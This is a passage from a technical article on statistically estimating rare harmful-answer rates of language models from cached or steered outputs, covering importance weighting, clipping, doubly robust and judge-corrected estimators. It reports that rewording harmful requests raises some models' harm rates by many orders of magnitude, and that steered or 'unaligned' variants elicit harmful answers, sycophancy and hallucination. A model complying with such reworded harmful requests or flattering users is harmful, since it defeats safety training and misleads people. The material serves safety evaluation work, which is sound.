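Angell and colleagues found jumps in harm probability larger than one in a million to one in a hundred just from paraphrasing requests, without a drastic change such as removing a model's safety training. They asked Grok-3, an xAI model, to rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways without attempting trickery. Grok-3 declined four requests on biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. They then estimated the harm probability of every version for three models by sampling from a less safe variant of each model and reweighting the results to match the original.

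| Model | Request | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Phi-4 | Spreading xenophobic attitudes | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

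Phi-4's rate of harmful answers to the gender request rises by a factor of 300 million when "make someone feel inferior" becomes "belittle someone". For the request about xenophobia, the new wording asks how such beliefs can be "most potently spread", and it elicits a harmful answer about one time in five. A cache of 10,000 Phi-4 answers to the original wording would have less than a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, so an estimate for the new wording based on that cache would almost certainly be zero.

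These figures are themselves weighted estimates, and the smallest are far too low to check directly. At a rate of 5 in a trillion, Phi-4 would give one harmful answer in about 200 billion, and Angell and colleagues' direct checks used at most 10,000 samples. A tiny estimate could also be an overlap failure, in which the less safe variant seldom produced the harmful answers that Phi-4 itself would give. For Qwen2.5-7B and the gender request, the estimate is 0.0, which can't literally be true of a model sampled from its full distribution. This result looks like the first row of the 10,000-answer table above.

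The high estimates are better supported, because Angell and colleagues checked them without weights. For each request in a subset of 100, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The table picks the worst of 25 rewrites, so it shows the effect an unlucky wording can have, not the effect of a typical one. Some rewrites also change more than the wording. One original prompt asks for help with a credit card dispute as a way to "trick" a shop into a refund, and the rewrite leaves out the trick. Still, someone who edits a prompt doesn't know beforehand whether the new wording is an unlucky one, and can't tell from how similar the two texts look whether the old answers can be reused.

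### Why longer answers overlap less

Even when a change has nothing to do with harm, overlap shrinks as answers get longer. Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the distance between the conditions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over outputs drawn from the target:

L = Σ p(y | x) · log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)].

"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proves that about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where L is the average log weight under the target, measured in nats (natural-log units). This holds if the log weights cluster around that average. With far fewer samples, even an estimate of the sum of the target's probabilities, which is known to be 1, will probably be wrong.

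The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so L grows with the text's length, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with coin tosses, where N tosses have N times the divergence of one. Changing a coin from 50–50 to about 57–43 gives a divergence of 0.01 nats per toss, and changing it to about 66–34 gives 0.05.

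| Divergence per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2 | 7 | 150 | 500 million |
| 0.02 nats | 3 | 55 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.05 nats | 12 | 22,000 | 70 billion | 3 × 10⁴³ |

For 500-token answers, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token requires about 150 cached answers, which is a practical number to collect. At 0.05 nats per token, the requirement rises to about 70 billion, which is more than anyone could collect. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that such bounds can also be used in reverse, to limit how different the two conditions may be for a given sample size. With ten thousand 500-token answers, the limit is about 0.018 nats per token.

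These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If the log weights follow a bell curve, a divergence of 5 nats implies a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is a factor of 24 in the weights, so the 150 could easily be several thousand.

For a harm rate, what counts is the divergence between the target's harmful answers and everything the logged condition produces. A step in one of Beh and colleagues' proofs splits it into two parts, and the number of samples becomes

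(1 / q_A) × e^(L_A),

where L_A is the divergence between the two conditions' harmful answers alone. The first factor is how many cached answers it takes to expect one harmful one. The second is the price of the harmful answers being different texts. In the example of one in a million against one in a hundred, the harmful answers all had the same weight, so the second factor was 1 and the first was a million.

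Length enters through the second factor, and how much it matters depends on where in the text the conditions differ. A new system prompt may change whether the model agrees to help but not how it writes once it has agreed. The divergence is then mostly in the first few tokens, so overlap is hardly worse for a long answer than for a short one. A system prompt that asks for a warmer tone shifts the probabilities slightly throughout the answer. This can ruin the overlap on 2,000-token answers without making the model any more or less dangerous. Landesberg and Narayan likewise conclude that logged coverage of typical target answers falls exponentially with length, even when the probabilities are exact.

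Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their number is hard to compute in practice because it requires knowing the target well. Beh and colleagues' exact condition suggests an easier check for anyone who can get a few harmful answers from the target. They can rescore those answers under both conditions and divide each weight by a rough guess at the target's harm rate. The result should be much smaller than the size of the cache. In the one-in-a-million example, it is 10,000 / 0.01, or one million, which is far larger than the cache of 10,000.

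### Reporting a range

If some of the target's behaviour is out of reach, an evaluator can still give limits for the harm rate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target's average into a part that the logged condition covers and a part that it doesn't. They estimate the covered part with weights as usual. The rest they can only bound. For a yes-or-no verdict, the extremes are that none of the uncovered answers is harmful or that all of them are. If u is the share of the target's probability outside the cache's reach, then, apart from sampling error,

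Ĥ ≤ H ≤ Ĥ + u.

The idea is older than off-policy evaluation. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) traces it to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990), who independently derived such limits for treatment effects.

Suppose the old service ran a filter that blocked every answer naming certain chemicals, and the new one runs without it. The weighted estimate of the harm rate from the cache is 0.2%. The evaluator generates 10,000 answers under the new condition and finds, with a word search that needs no expert, that 50 of them name one of the chemicals, so u is 0.5%. The harm rate is then between 0.2% and 0.7%. If that range is too wide for the decision, the evaluator can send the expert just those 50 answers instead of all 10,000.

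The same reasoning can cover answers that the logged condition could have produced but almost never did. Any particular long text is improbable, so the evaluator has to set aside a category of answers instead of individual texts. In the one-in-a-million example, this category could be every answer that doesn't open with a refusal. If those make up 1.5% of the target's answers, the evaluator reports "between 0% and 1.5%" instead of "0%", and the range includes the true 1%.

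The smaller u is, the more informative the limits are. In the top-p example u was 87%, so the limits exclude very little. Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the outcome changes smoothly, so that a case close to a covered one can't have a very different average outcome. In two partly simulated examples, this gave tighter limits that were still valid. The evaluator must choose how fast the outcome may change, and Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values to see how much the conclusion depends on that choice. I expect the smoothness assumption to be hard to defend for harmful text, because changing one quantity in a recipe can turn a useless answer into a dangerous one.

 

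Another option is to replace the target with a similar one that stays within what the logs cover. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that do this and points out that it differs from evaluating the original target. The difference is serious for a safety evaluation, because the part left out is the new behaviour.

*OTROPE* keeps the original target but relaxes what counts as a match. It compares answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so two answers in different words can still be close. The evaluator generates new answers under the target condition and has an automatic judge score them. The evaluator then uses old answers with human labels to correct the judge's errors, giving the most weight to those most like the new answers. This avoids probability ratios, and in the method's own tests it beat the weighted estimators when overlap was weak. But it can't make up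 for a cache without harmful examples. If people labelled every old answer harmless, each correction is zero or negative, so the cache can lower the judge's estimate of the harm rate but not raise it.

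## Estimators: plain weighting, clipping, prediction and their combination

Even when a cache covers the target's harmful answers, the evaluator has to choose a formula for combining weights and verdicts into one estimate. The formulas differ in bias, the average error of their estimates, and in variance, how much those estimates change from one cache to the next. The example of 1,000 cached answers is small enough that we can calculate both. Its harm rate is 1% under the logged condition and 5% under the target, and the weights are 0.89 for refusals, 1.67 for partial answers and 5 for harmful ones.

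### Plain and self-normalised weighting

Plain weighting is the estimate used so far, Ĥ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · hᵢ. It is unbiased if the weights are correct and the cache's source covers the target's harmful answers. Its standard error in the example is 1.57 percentage points.

Wrong weights bias the estimate. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average, under the target, of each outcome multiplied by the relative error of its weight. If the logged probabilities are all 10% too high, every weight is 9% too low, and so is the estimate.

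In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out another flaw in plain weighting. Adding a constant to every verdict doesn't add the same constant to the estimate, so the estimated rates of harmful and harmless answers may not add up to 100%. For example, if the cache happens to contain 13 harmful answers, 90 partial ones and 897 refusals, plain weighting gives 6.5% harmful and 94.7% harmless, a total of 101.2%.

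The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĥ_SN = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the verdicts, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It requires the logged condition to cover the target's harmless answers too. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that it converges to the true rate. As the cache grows, the average of w · h settles at H and the average of w settles at 1, so their ratio settles at H. In a finite cache it has a small bias, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. In the example it is about 0.02 points too low. Its variance is approximately

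(average of w² · (h − H)² under the logged condition) / n,

for a standard error of 1.51 points, slightly better than plain weighting.

When the riskier condition is the source and the safer one is the target, the order reverses, with standard errors of 0.138 points for plain weighting and 0.144 for self-normalised weighting. Owen gives a general reason: plain weighting can in principle reach zero variance if the source produces only harmful answers, in the right proportions, whereas the self-normalised estimate's standard error can't fall below 2H(1 − H)/√n. For a rare event, the best source for the self-normalised estimate produces harmful answers half the time.

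An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor cancels out of the self-normalised estimate, so the estimate is unaffected if every logged probability is 10% too high. The same cancellation also hides missing overlap. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate no longer converges to the right value when the average weight isn't 1. In the earlier top-p example, every cached answer had a weight of 0.13. If 1% of those answers are harmful, plain weighting gives 0.13% and leaves out the 87% of the target's probability that falls on answers the cache couldn't contain. Self-normalised weighting gives 1%, which is correct only if those missing answers are harmful at the same rate as the cached ones.

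### Clipped weights

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, a common remedy is to cap them. The usual version, which Swaminathan and Joachims describe, replaces every weight above a limit M with M itself:

Ĥ_M = (1/n) Σ min(M, wᵢ) · hᵢ.

With a limit of 2, each of the ten harmful answers in the example counts twice instead of five times. The estimate is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02, but the true harm rate is 0.05.

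Clipping also reduces the standard error from 1.57 points to 0.63, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy than the unclipped one. With this smaller error, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.2% and excludes the true value. A larger cache would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

On average, the shortfall is the sum of p − M · q over the harmful answers whose weights exceed M, which here is 0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.03. The clipped estimate therefore can't on average exceed M times the logged harm rate. With a limit of 2, if a system prompt makes harmful answers fifty times as frequent, the estimate will on average show at most a doubling.

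Clipping therefore underestimates the rate of harmful answers when the target is riskier, because harmful answers then carry the largest weights. When the target is safer, harmful answers mostly have weights below 1, so clipping doesn't change them. In the reversed example, their weights are all 0.2 and the clipped estimate is still 1%.

Clipping can be worthwhile when it adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. In the example, clipping at 2 has the lower mean squared error as long as the cache holds fewer than about 230 answers. Some methods choose how far to shrink the weights by minimising a bound on that error, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. But mean squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and a safety evaluator should usually treat them differently. Self-normalising may also be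 a better way to reduce variance. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found it more effective in practice than clipping.

An evaluator who clips can err towards overstating harm by estimating the rate of harmless answers with clipped weights and subtracting it from 1. Clipping can only lower the estimated harmless rate, so it can only raise the resulting harm rate. A limit of 2 gives 1 − 950/1,000 = 5%, because no harmless answer has a weight above 2, and a limit of 1.5 gives 6.5%. On average, the true harm rate lies between the harm rate estimated directly with clipped weights and this higher estimate. This holds even where overlap is missing, because any of the target's probability on answers the cache doesn't cover counts as harmful in the higher estimate. For long answers, whose weights vary far more than in this example, the higher estimate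 may be too high to be useful.

### Several caches from different conditions

A developer will often have outputs from several old system prompts or model versions. One way to use them all is to weight each output by the condition it came from and average everything. A better way is to treat the caches as one sample from a mixture. If cache j holds a share αⱼ of all n outputs, the denominator of the weight becomes the average of the logged distributions:

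Ĥ_pool = (1/n) Σ hᵢ · p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼqⱼ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This assumes all the caches use the same mix of prompts. The estimate is unbiased if every harmful answer could have come from at least one logged condition, whereas separate weights require every condition to be able to produce all of them. Its variance is no higher than that of plain weighting applied to a random sample from the mixture.

The earlier example with fraud and malware answers shows how much this can help. Suppose cache A comes from a condition where the model often explains fraud and almost never writes malware, cache B comes from a condition where it does the opposite, and each cache holds 500 answers.

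| Harmful answer | Target | Condition A | Condition B | Weight in A alone | Weight in B alone | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.8% | 4.99% | 0.01% | 0.16 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Malware | 0.2% | 0.01% | 2% | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The standard error is about 1.85 points with separate weights, which is too large to be useful for a true rate of 1%, and 0.17 points with pooled weights. Pooling reduces the error because condition B produces many malware answers, so the estimate no longer depends on rare ones that each count twenty times.

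Owen calls this the balance heuristic, a method from computer graphics that Eric Veach co-invented. Owen's slides explain that it beats separate weights because one divided by the average of several positive numbers is never more than the average of one divided by each. It requires extra rescoring, since the evaluator needs every stored answer's probability under every logged condition, not just the one that produced it.

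Logs from a system that kept changing can be treated as many small caches. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluated the final version of a teaching system on records from all its earlier rounds, weighting each record by the policy of its own round. The early rounds had assigned much easier exercises. The plain weighting estimate was below the reference value, and the self-normalised estimate was above it. In theory, plain weighting should be right on average because of a few very large weights from the early rounds, but a single dataset may not contain them.

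The evaluator can also include fresh outputs from the target in the mixture. If they make up a share α of the total, no weight can exceed 1/α, so with one fresh answer in ten the largest possible weight is 10. Owen describes these "defensive mixtures" as a safeguard against a badly chosen source. In the one-in-a-million example, replacing 1,000 of the 10,000 cached answers with fresh ones would change the typical estimate from 0% to about 1%, give or take 0.3 points. Nearly all the information in the new estimate comes from the fresh answers.

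### Predicting the verdict

An outcome model predicts the verdict an answer would receive, either as a yes or no or as a probability m(x, y). It can be a classifier that the evaluator trains on the cached verdicts, or a cheap automatic judge. The outcome-model estimate, which statisticians call the direct method, averages its predictions over the target's answers:

Ĥ_OM = (1/n) Σᵢ m̄(xᵢ), where m̄(x) = Σ p(y | x) · m(x, y) over all answers y.

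Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the evaluator generates some answers under the target condition and averages their predicted verdicts, without needing an expert to read the answers.

Prediction uses no weights, so its variance is usually small. The variance is that of m̄ between prompts divided by n, plus a little noise from the generated answers. The bias is the average of m − h over the target's outputs, and it doesn't shrink as the cache grows. Dudík and colleagues warn that a model fitted without reference to the target may be accurate mainly on outputs the target rarely produces. For example, a cache of refusals gives a classifier very few training examples of the answers that matter for the estimate.

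### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's figure and uses the cache to correct it:

Ĥ_DR = (1/n) Σ [ m̄(xᵢ) + wᵢ · (hᵢ − m(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ].

The second term is the plain weighted average of the model's errors. To see why one wrong component does not bias the estimate, let w be the true weight, ŵ the weight the evaluator uses, and E_p the average over the target's outputs.

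1. The first term averages to E_p[m], which misses the true rate by E_p[m − h].
2. The second term averages ŵ · (h − m) over logged outputs. Multiplying by the true weight turns a logged average into a target average, so multiplying by ŵ leaves a factor ŵ/w behind, and the term averages to E_p[(ŵ/w)(h − m)].
3. Adding the two gives the total error, E_p[(1 − ŵ/w)(m − h)].

The combined estimator's error is the product of two terms, one for the error in the weights and one for the error in the outcome model. It is therefore zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct, however bad the other is. When both are slightly off, the error is the product of two small numbers.

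In the three-answer example, suppose an imperfect outcome model predicts a probability of harm of 0 for refusals, 0.2 for partial answers and 0.6 for harmful ones. The model alone gives an estimate of 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 6%. The 90 partial answers contribute a correction of 90 × 1.67 × (0 − 0.2) = −30, and the ten harmful ones contribute 10 × 5 × (1 − 0.6) = +20. The total of −10, divided by 1,000, is −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate to the correct value of 5%. Now suppose the evaluator's logged probability for harmful answers is also twice the true one, so their weight is 2.5 instead of 5.

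| Weights | Outcome model | Plain weighting | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Right | Wrong | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Wrong | Right | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.5% | 6% | 4% |

In the last row, the doubly robust estimate is one point too low. This error is as large as the outcome model's alone, and more dangerous because it is an underestimate. Clipped weights also count as wrong in this sense. With correct weights clipped at 2 and the imperfect outcome model, the doubly robust estimate is 3.8%, compared with 2% for clipping alone.

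Even a mediocre outcome model can reduce the variance, because the large weights now multiply its errors instead of the verdicts. With correct weights and the imperfect model above, the standard error falls from 1.57 to 0.71 points if the evaluator has generated enough answers to know m̄ precisely. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, tested this on nine public classification datasets. They hid the result for every class except one picked at random, estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining results, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. Their simple linear outcome model was badly biased on its own. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error.

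The evaluator shouldn't fit the outcome model on the same verdicts used to correct it. A flexible model can fit the cached verdicts exactly, which makes h − m zero throughout the cache and removes the correction, even if the model predicts poorly on new data. Dudík and colleagues suggest splitting the data and fitting the model on only one part.

The guarantee also fails for outputs the cache doesn't contain, because step 2 converts a logged average into a target average only for answers the logged condition can produce. Suppose the target condition explains fraud in 0.8% of its answers and writes malware in another 0.2%, while the logged condition never writes malware. A classifier trained on the cache labels fraud correctly but labels malware harmless, so its predictions give an estimate of 0.8% instead of the true 1%. It makes no mistakes on the cached answers, so the correction is zero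 and the doubly robust estimate is also 0.8%. The evaluator sees correct weights and no classifier errors, but neither provides evidence about malware.

If the logged condition does write malware very occasionally, as in the earlier example, the estimator is unbiased again. Most caches will still contain no malware, and a cache of 1,000 with a single malware answer gives an estimate of about 2.8%. When overlap is this poor, the weighted correction can add more noise than information. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the doubly robust estimator did slightly worse than fresh outputs scored by a calibrated judge, which they attribute to this noise.

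The formula can also work without text probabilities when the change has a convenient structure. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that generate several answers and return the highest-scoring one.

### Reusing the labels instead of the outputs

An evaluator who can run the target has another way to benefit from old expert work. It is to generate fresh outputs, have a cheap judge score them all, and use the old labels only to find out how often the judge is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic method. Write f for the judge's verdict. With N fresh outputs and n labelled ones, the estimate is

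Ĥ_PP = (average of f over the fresh outputs) − (average of f − h over the labelled outputs),

with a standard error of

√(variance of (f − h)/n + variance of f/N).

Fresh outputs are easy to generate, so N can be large, which makes the second part small. The first part is small if the judge rarely disagrees with the expert. If the judge is inaccurate, the interval can be wider than one computed from the expert's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

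The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. Old labels break this assumption because they belong to outputs from the logged condition. The estimate is then biased by the difference between the judge's average error on the target's outputs and on the logged ones. The method is in effect the doubly robust estimator with every weight set to 1. It requires no overlap of outputs and no probabilities, but the judge's average error must be the same under both conditions.

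Suppose experts labelled 2,000 old answers and found 100 harmful. The judge flags 80 of those 100 and 38 of the 1,900 harmless ones. That is 5.9% of the old answers, compared with the 5% that are harmful, so its average error is +0.9 percentage points. The evaluator then generates 20,000 answers under a new system prompt, and the judge flags 17.6% of them. If the average error is the same under the new prompt, subtracting 0.9 gives an estimate of 16.7%, with a 95% interval of about 15.8% to 17.6%.

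But suppose the judge still flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. Then a flag rate of 17.6% means the true harm rate is 20%, because 0.8 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 17.6%. The judge's average error has moved from +0.9 points to −2.4 because there are more harmful answers for it to miss. Subtracting the old average error therefore understates the harm rate of a riskier target, as clipping does.

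*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds its correction from the two error rates separately. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the judge catches, here 80%, and specificity is the share of negative cases it passes, here 98%. The corrected rate is

H = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which gives (0.176 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 20%. The interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the flagged share, and here it is roughly 17.8% to 22.2%. Most of that width comes from having only 100 harmful answers in the labelled set.

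This correction still fails if the target's harmful answers are harder for the judge to recognise. A judge that catches 80% of fraud explanations may catch far less malware, and an evaluator can't detect this from old labels that include no malware. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one calibration for several models needs justification, and recommends reporting how much the judge's accuracy differs between them. Landesberg and Narayan propose labelling a small sample of the target's own outputs and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. With about 200 such labels, the 3.3-point change in average error in the example above would be roughly twice its standard error. If an evaluator can generate fresh outputs, correcting the judge is usually a better use of old expert work than weighting the old outputs, because a small number of new labels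 can test the correction's main assumption.

### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval for a weighted estimate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the cache itself. For plain weighting it is

√(Σ (wᵢhᵢ − Ĥ)²) / n,

and for self-normalised weighting it is

√(Σ wᵢ²(hᵢ − Ĥ_SN)²) / Σ wᵢ.

Both follow from variance estimates in Rebeschini's lecture slides. In the three-answer example, the plain interval is 1.9% to 8.1%. When the cache has several answers to each prompt, the evaluator should first average w · h within each prompt, then treat each prompt's average as one observation. The reason is the same one Miller gives for benchmark questions that share a passage.

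These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when a few outputs account for most of the total. Even in the mild three-answer example, the interval misses the true rate in about 7% of caches instead of 5%, and in roughly nine in ten of those misses it lies below the true rate. The number of harmful answers in the cache varies around ten, and each adds half a point to the estimate. A cache with few of them gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, since both are calculated from the same answers.

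When weights are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large weights are rare but account for much of the average, the interval can miss the true value almost every time. In the one-in-a-million example, 99% of caches contain no harmful answer, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true value of 1% in only about one cache out of 100, instead of 95.

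Owen warns that importance weighting can have infinite variance, in which case the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. For texts of limited length from two models that sample from their full distributions, the variance is finite, because there are only finitely many possible texts and each has a finite weight. But the bell curve may still be inaccurate at any cache size that could be collected. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest clipping to guarantee a finite variance, but then the interval describes the clipped quantity and can miss the true rate, as the interval of 0.8% to 3.2% did when the true rate was 5%.

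A safer interval uses an upper limit on the weights that the evaluator knows in advance, not just the largest weight in the cache. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues prove one for the doubly robust estimator that holds at any sample size. With exact weights that never exceed M, and a 95% level, the margin is at least

2 × (1 + M) × 3.69 / n.

For the one-in-a-million example, where M is 10,000, this is more than seven, or 700 percentage points, so the interval covers every harm rate from 0% to 100%. That is the correct conclusion from that cache. For the three-answer example, the full formula gives a margin of about 6 points, twice that of the normal approximation. Dudík and colleagues expect such bounds to be too loose in most settings.

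*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* derives a lower limit for the self-normalised estimate that allows for both its bias and its spread. A safety evaluator needs an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, and can get one by finding a lower limit on the rate of harmless answers and subtracting it from 1.

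## Rare harmful outputs: sampling a less safe variant and weighting back

A riskier condition is a good source for estimating a safer one, as the example with harm rates of 5% and 1% showed. An evaluator studying a rare failure can therefore deliberately sample from a proposal model, a variant that shows the failure more often than the model under study. The evaluator then applies the usual importance weights, with the proposal model as the logged condition and the model under study as the target.

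Sampling from a less safe variant can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the variant does so one time in five. Five hundred answers from the variant would contain about 100 harmful ones, with an average weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If those weights were all equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the rate, and direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that. Real weights are far from equal, and most of the effort in these methods goes into making them more even.

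### What makes a good proposal model

The ideal source for plain weighting gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Nobody can sample from it directly, because that would require knowing how likely each unfinished answer is to turn out harmful.

Angell and colleagues approximate it with activation steering. As a language model generates text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering shifts those numbers in a direction associated with the behaviour of interest. Steering needs no retraining, and the evaluator can set its strength. Prompting or further training could also produce a less safe variant.

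Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also changes which ones appear, so the original model's harmful answers can become rare in the sample and heavily weighted, like the malware answers in the earlier example. Angell and colleagues tried several strengths, comparing estimates from 500 samples with direct estimates from 10,000. For every model, a carefully tuned proposal had a lower error than the others they tried. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* alters the model's parameters instead of its activations, but this involves the same trade-off, because keeping the proposal close to the original limits how much it can raise the failure rate. The paper also finds that reinforcing the failures already observed can be a poor way to build a proposal.

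*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* works without a second model. It takes a finished text, cuts it at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores on some measure. Repeating this many times produces samples from a tilted version of the original distribution,

p(y) · e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where φ is the score, λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method pools samples from several tilts as one mixture, like the pooled caches described earlier. Since p appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, it cancels, and the weight depends only on the score and the constants Z, which have to be estimated from the same samples. The experiments measured how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes something hard to read, so they are a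 demonstration of the technique and not a test on harm. Successive samples also share text, which makes them worth fewer independent ones.

### Mixing with the original model and switching back to it

Angell and colleagues use two devices to keep the steered model close to the original. The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix(token) = (1 − α) · q_unsafe(token) + α · p(token).

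Because q_mix is at least α · p, the ratio p / q_mix for a token can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, the limit is 2.

For a whole answer of T tokens, however, the limit on the weight is (1/α)^T. With α = 0.5 and 300 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁰, which is too large to be useful. The defensive mixture described earlier limits the whole answer's weight to 1/α because it chooses between the two models once per answer. Mixing at every token still brings the probabilities closer together at each step, so the ratios tend to be nearer to 1.

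The other technique is to generate only the first few tokens with the unsafe model and the rest with the original. After the switch, the proposal is the original model, so every token's ratio is 1. If the switch comes after 10 tokens and α is 0.5, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024, however long the answer is.

Switching from the less safe variant to the original model partway through an answer works well for refusals, because the opening words often determine whether the model helps. If the variant begins with an offer of help, the original model may continue by helping. If the switch comes too early, the original model may still refuse, and the proposal then yields too few harmful answers to be useful.

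The evaluator therefore has to choose a steering strength, a mixing share and a switching point. Angell and colleagues first generate answers under many random combinations of these settings and judge them. They then score each candidate combination by

−(1/k) Σ wᵢ · hᵢ · log q(yᵢ | x),

where k is the number of answers and q is the candidate's probability for each, and pick the lowest score. Only harmful answers count in the sum, and the weights make them count as often as the original model would give them. The winner is therefore the combination most likely to produce the original's own harmful answers.

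Evaluating a candidate means rescoring stored outputs, not generating new ones, so the tuning is itself a small case of reuse. It also has the usual weakness of reuse, because if none of the random combinations produced a certain kind of harm, the stored outputs give the search no basis for preferring a proposal that would.

### How well the estimates matched direct sampling

The main test used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as the repeated-sampling experiment described at the start. Angell and colleagues tuned the proposal on a tenth of the requests and used one setting per model for all 313. For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates agreed well. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, for example estimating a rate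 of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Those 10,000 direct samples are a weak standard for the rarest harms, because a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 means only one harmful answer. Even with ten harmful answers, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 1,000.

The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Evaluators most need the method for these requests. The experiment is good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, and rougher evidence around 1 in 10,000.

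Angell and colleagues also tested two failures that ordinary questions can bring out: sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (making up facts). They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 20 leading questions for each failure, such as one about the mating habits of a fictitious tree octopus. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure only if both scores were at least 50. Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and their advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer failure. The measured rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the questions were few and were chosen to provoke the failures.

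Rates for single requests can also feed a forecast about new ones. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose harm rate is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new requests has a rate above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one request in 1,000 has a harm rate above 10%, a batch of 1,000 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was an easy version of the task because they split the rewrites at random. Each original request had 25 rewrites, so almost every request in the second group had a rewording of itself in the first. Forecasting for requests on new subjects would be harder.

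The method requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning first. For a model that does reason first, the weight must include the probability of both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. The few thousand extra tokens could make the weights too uneven to be useful unless the switch to the original model comes early. The effect of the unsafe opening would then have to last through all of the reasoning.

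### When the definition of harm changes afterwards

When a policy change alters the definition of harm, evaluators only need to judge the answers in an ordinary cache again. A cache from a proposal model is harder to adapt because the evaluator built that model to produce outputs that were harmful under the old definition.

A narrower definition usually causes little trouble. Every answer it counts was also harmful under the old one, so the proposal is likely to have produced some. A wider definition is riskier, because the newly included answers may be ones that the proposal avoids. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give a lower limit for the resulting error. Let ρ be the share of the new harm rate that comes from newly included answers, and η the probability that the proposal produces one of them. With n samples,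 the standard error divided by the harm rate is at least

√((ρ²/η − 1) / n).

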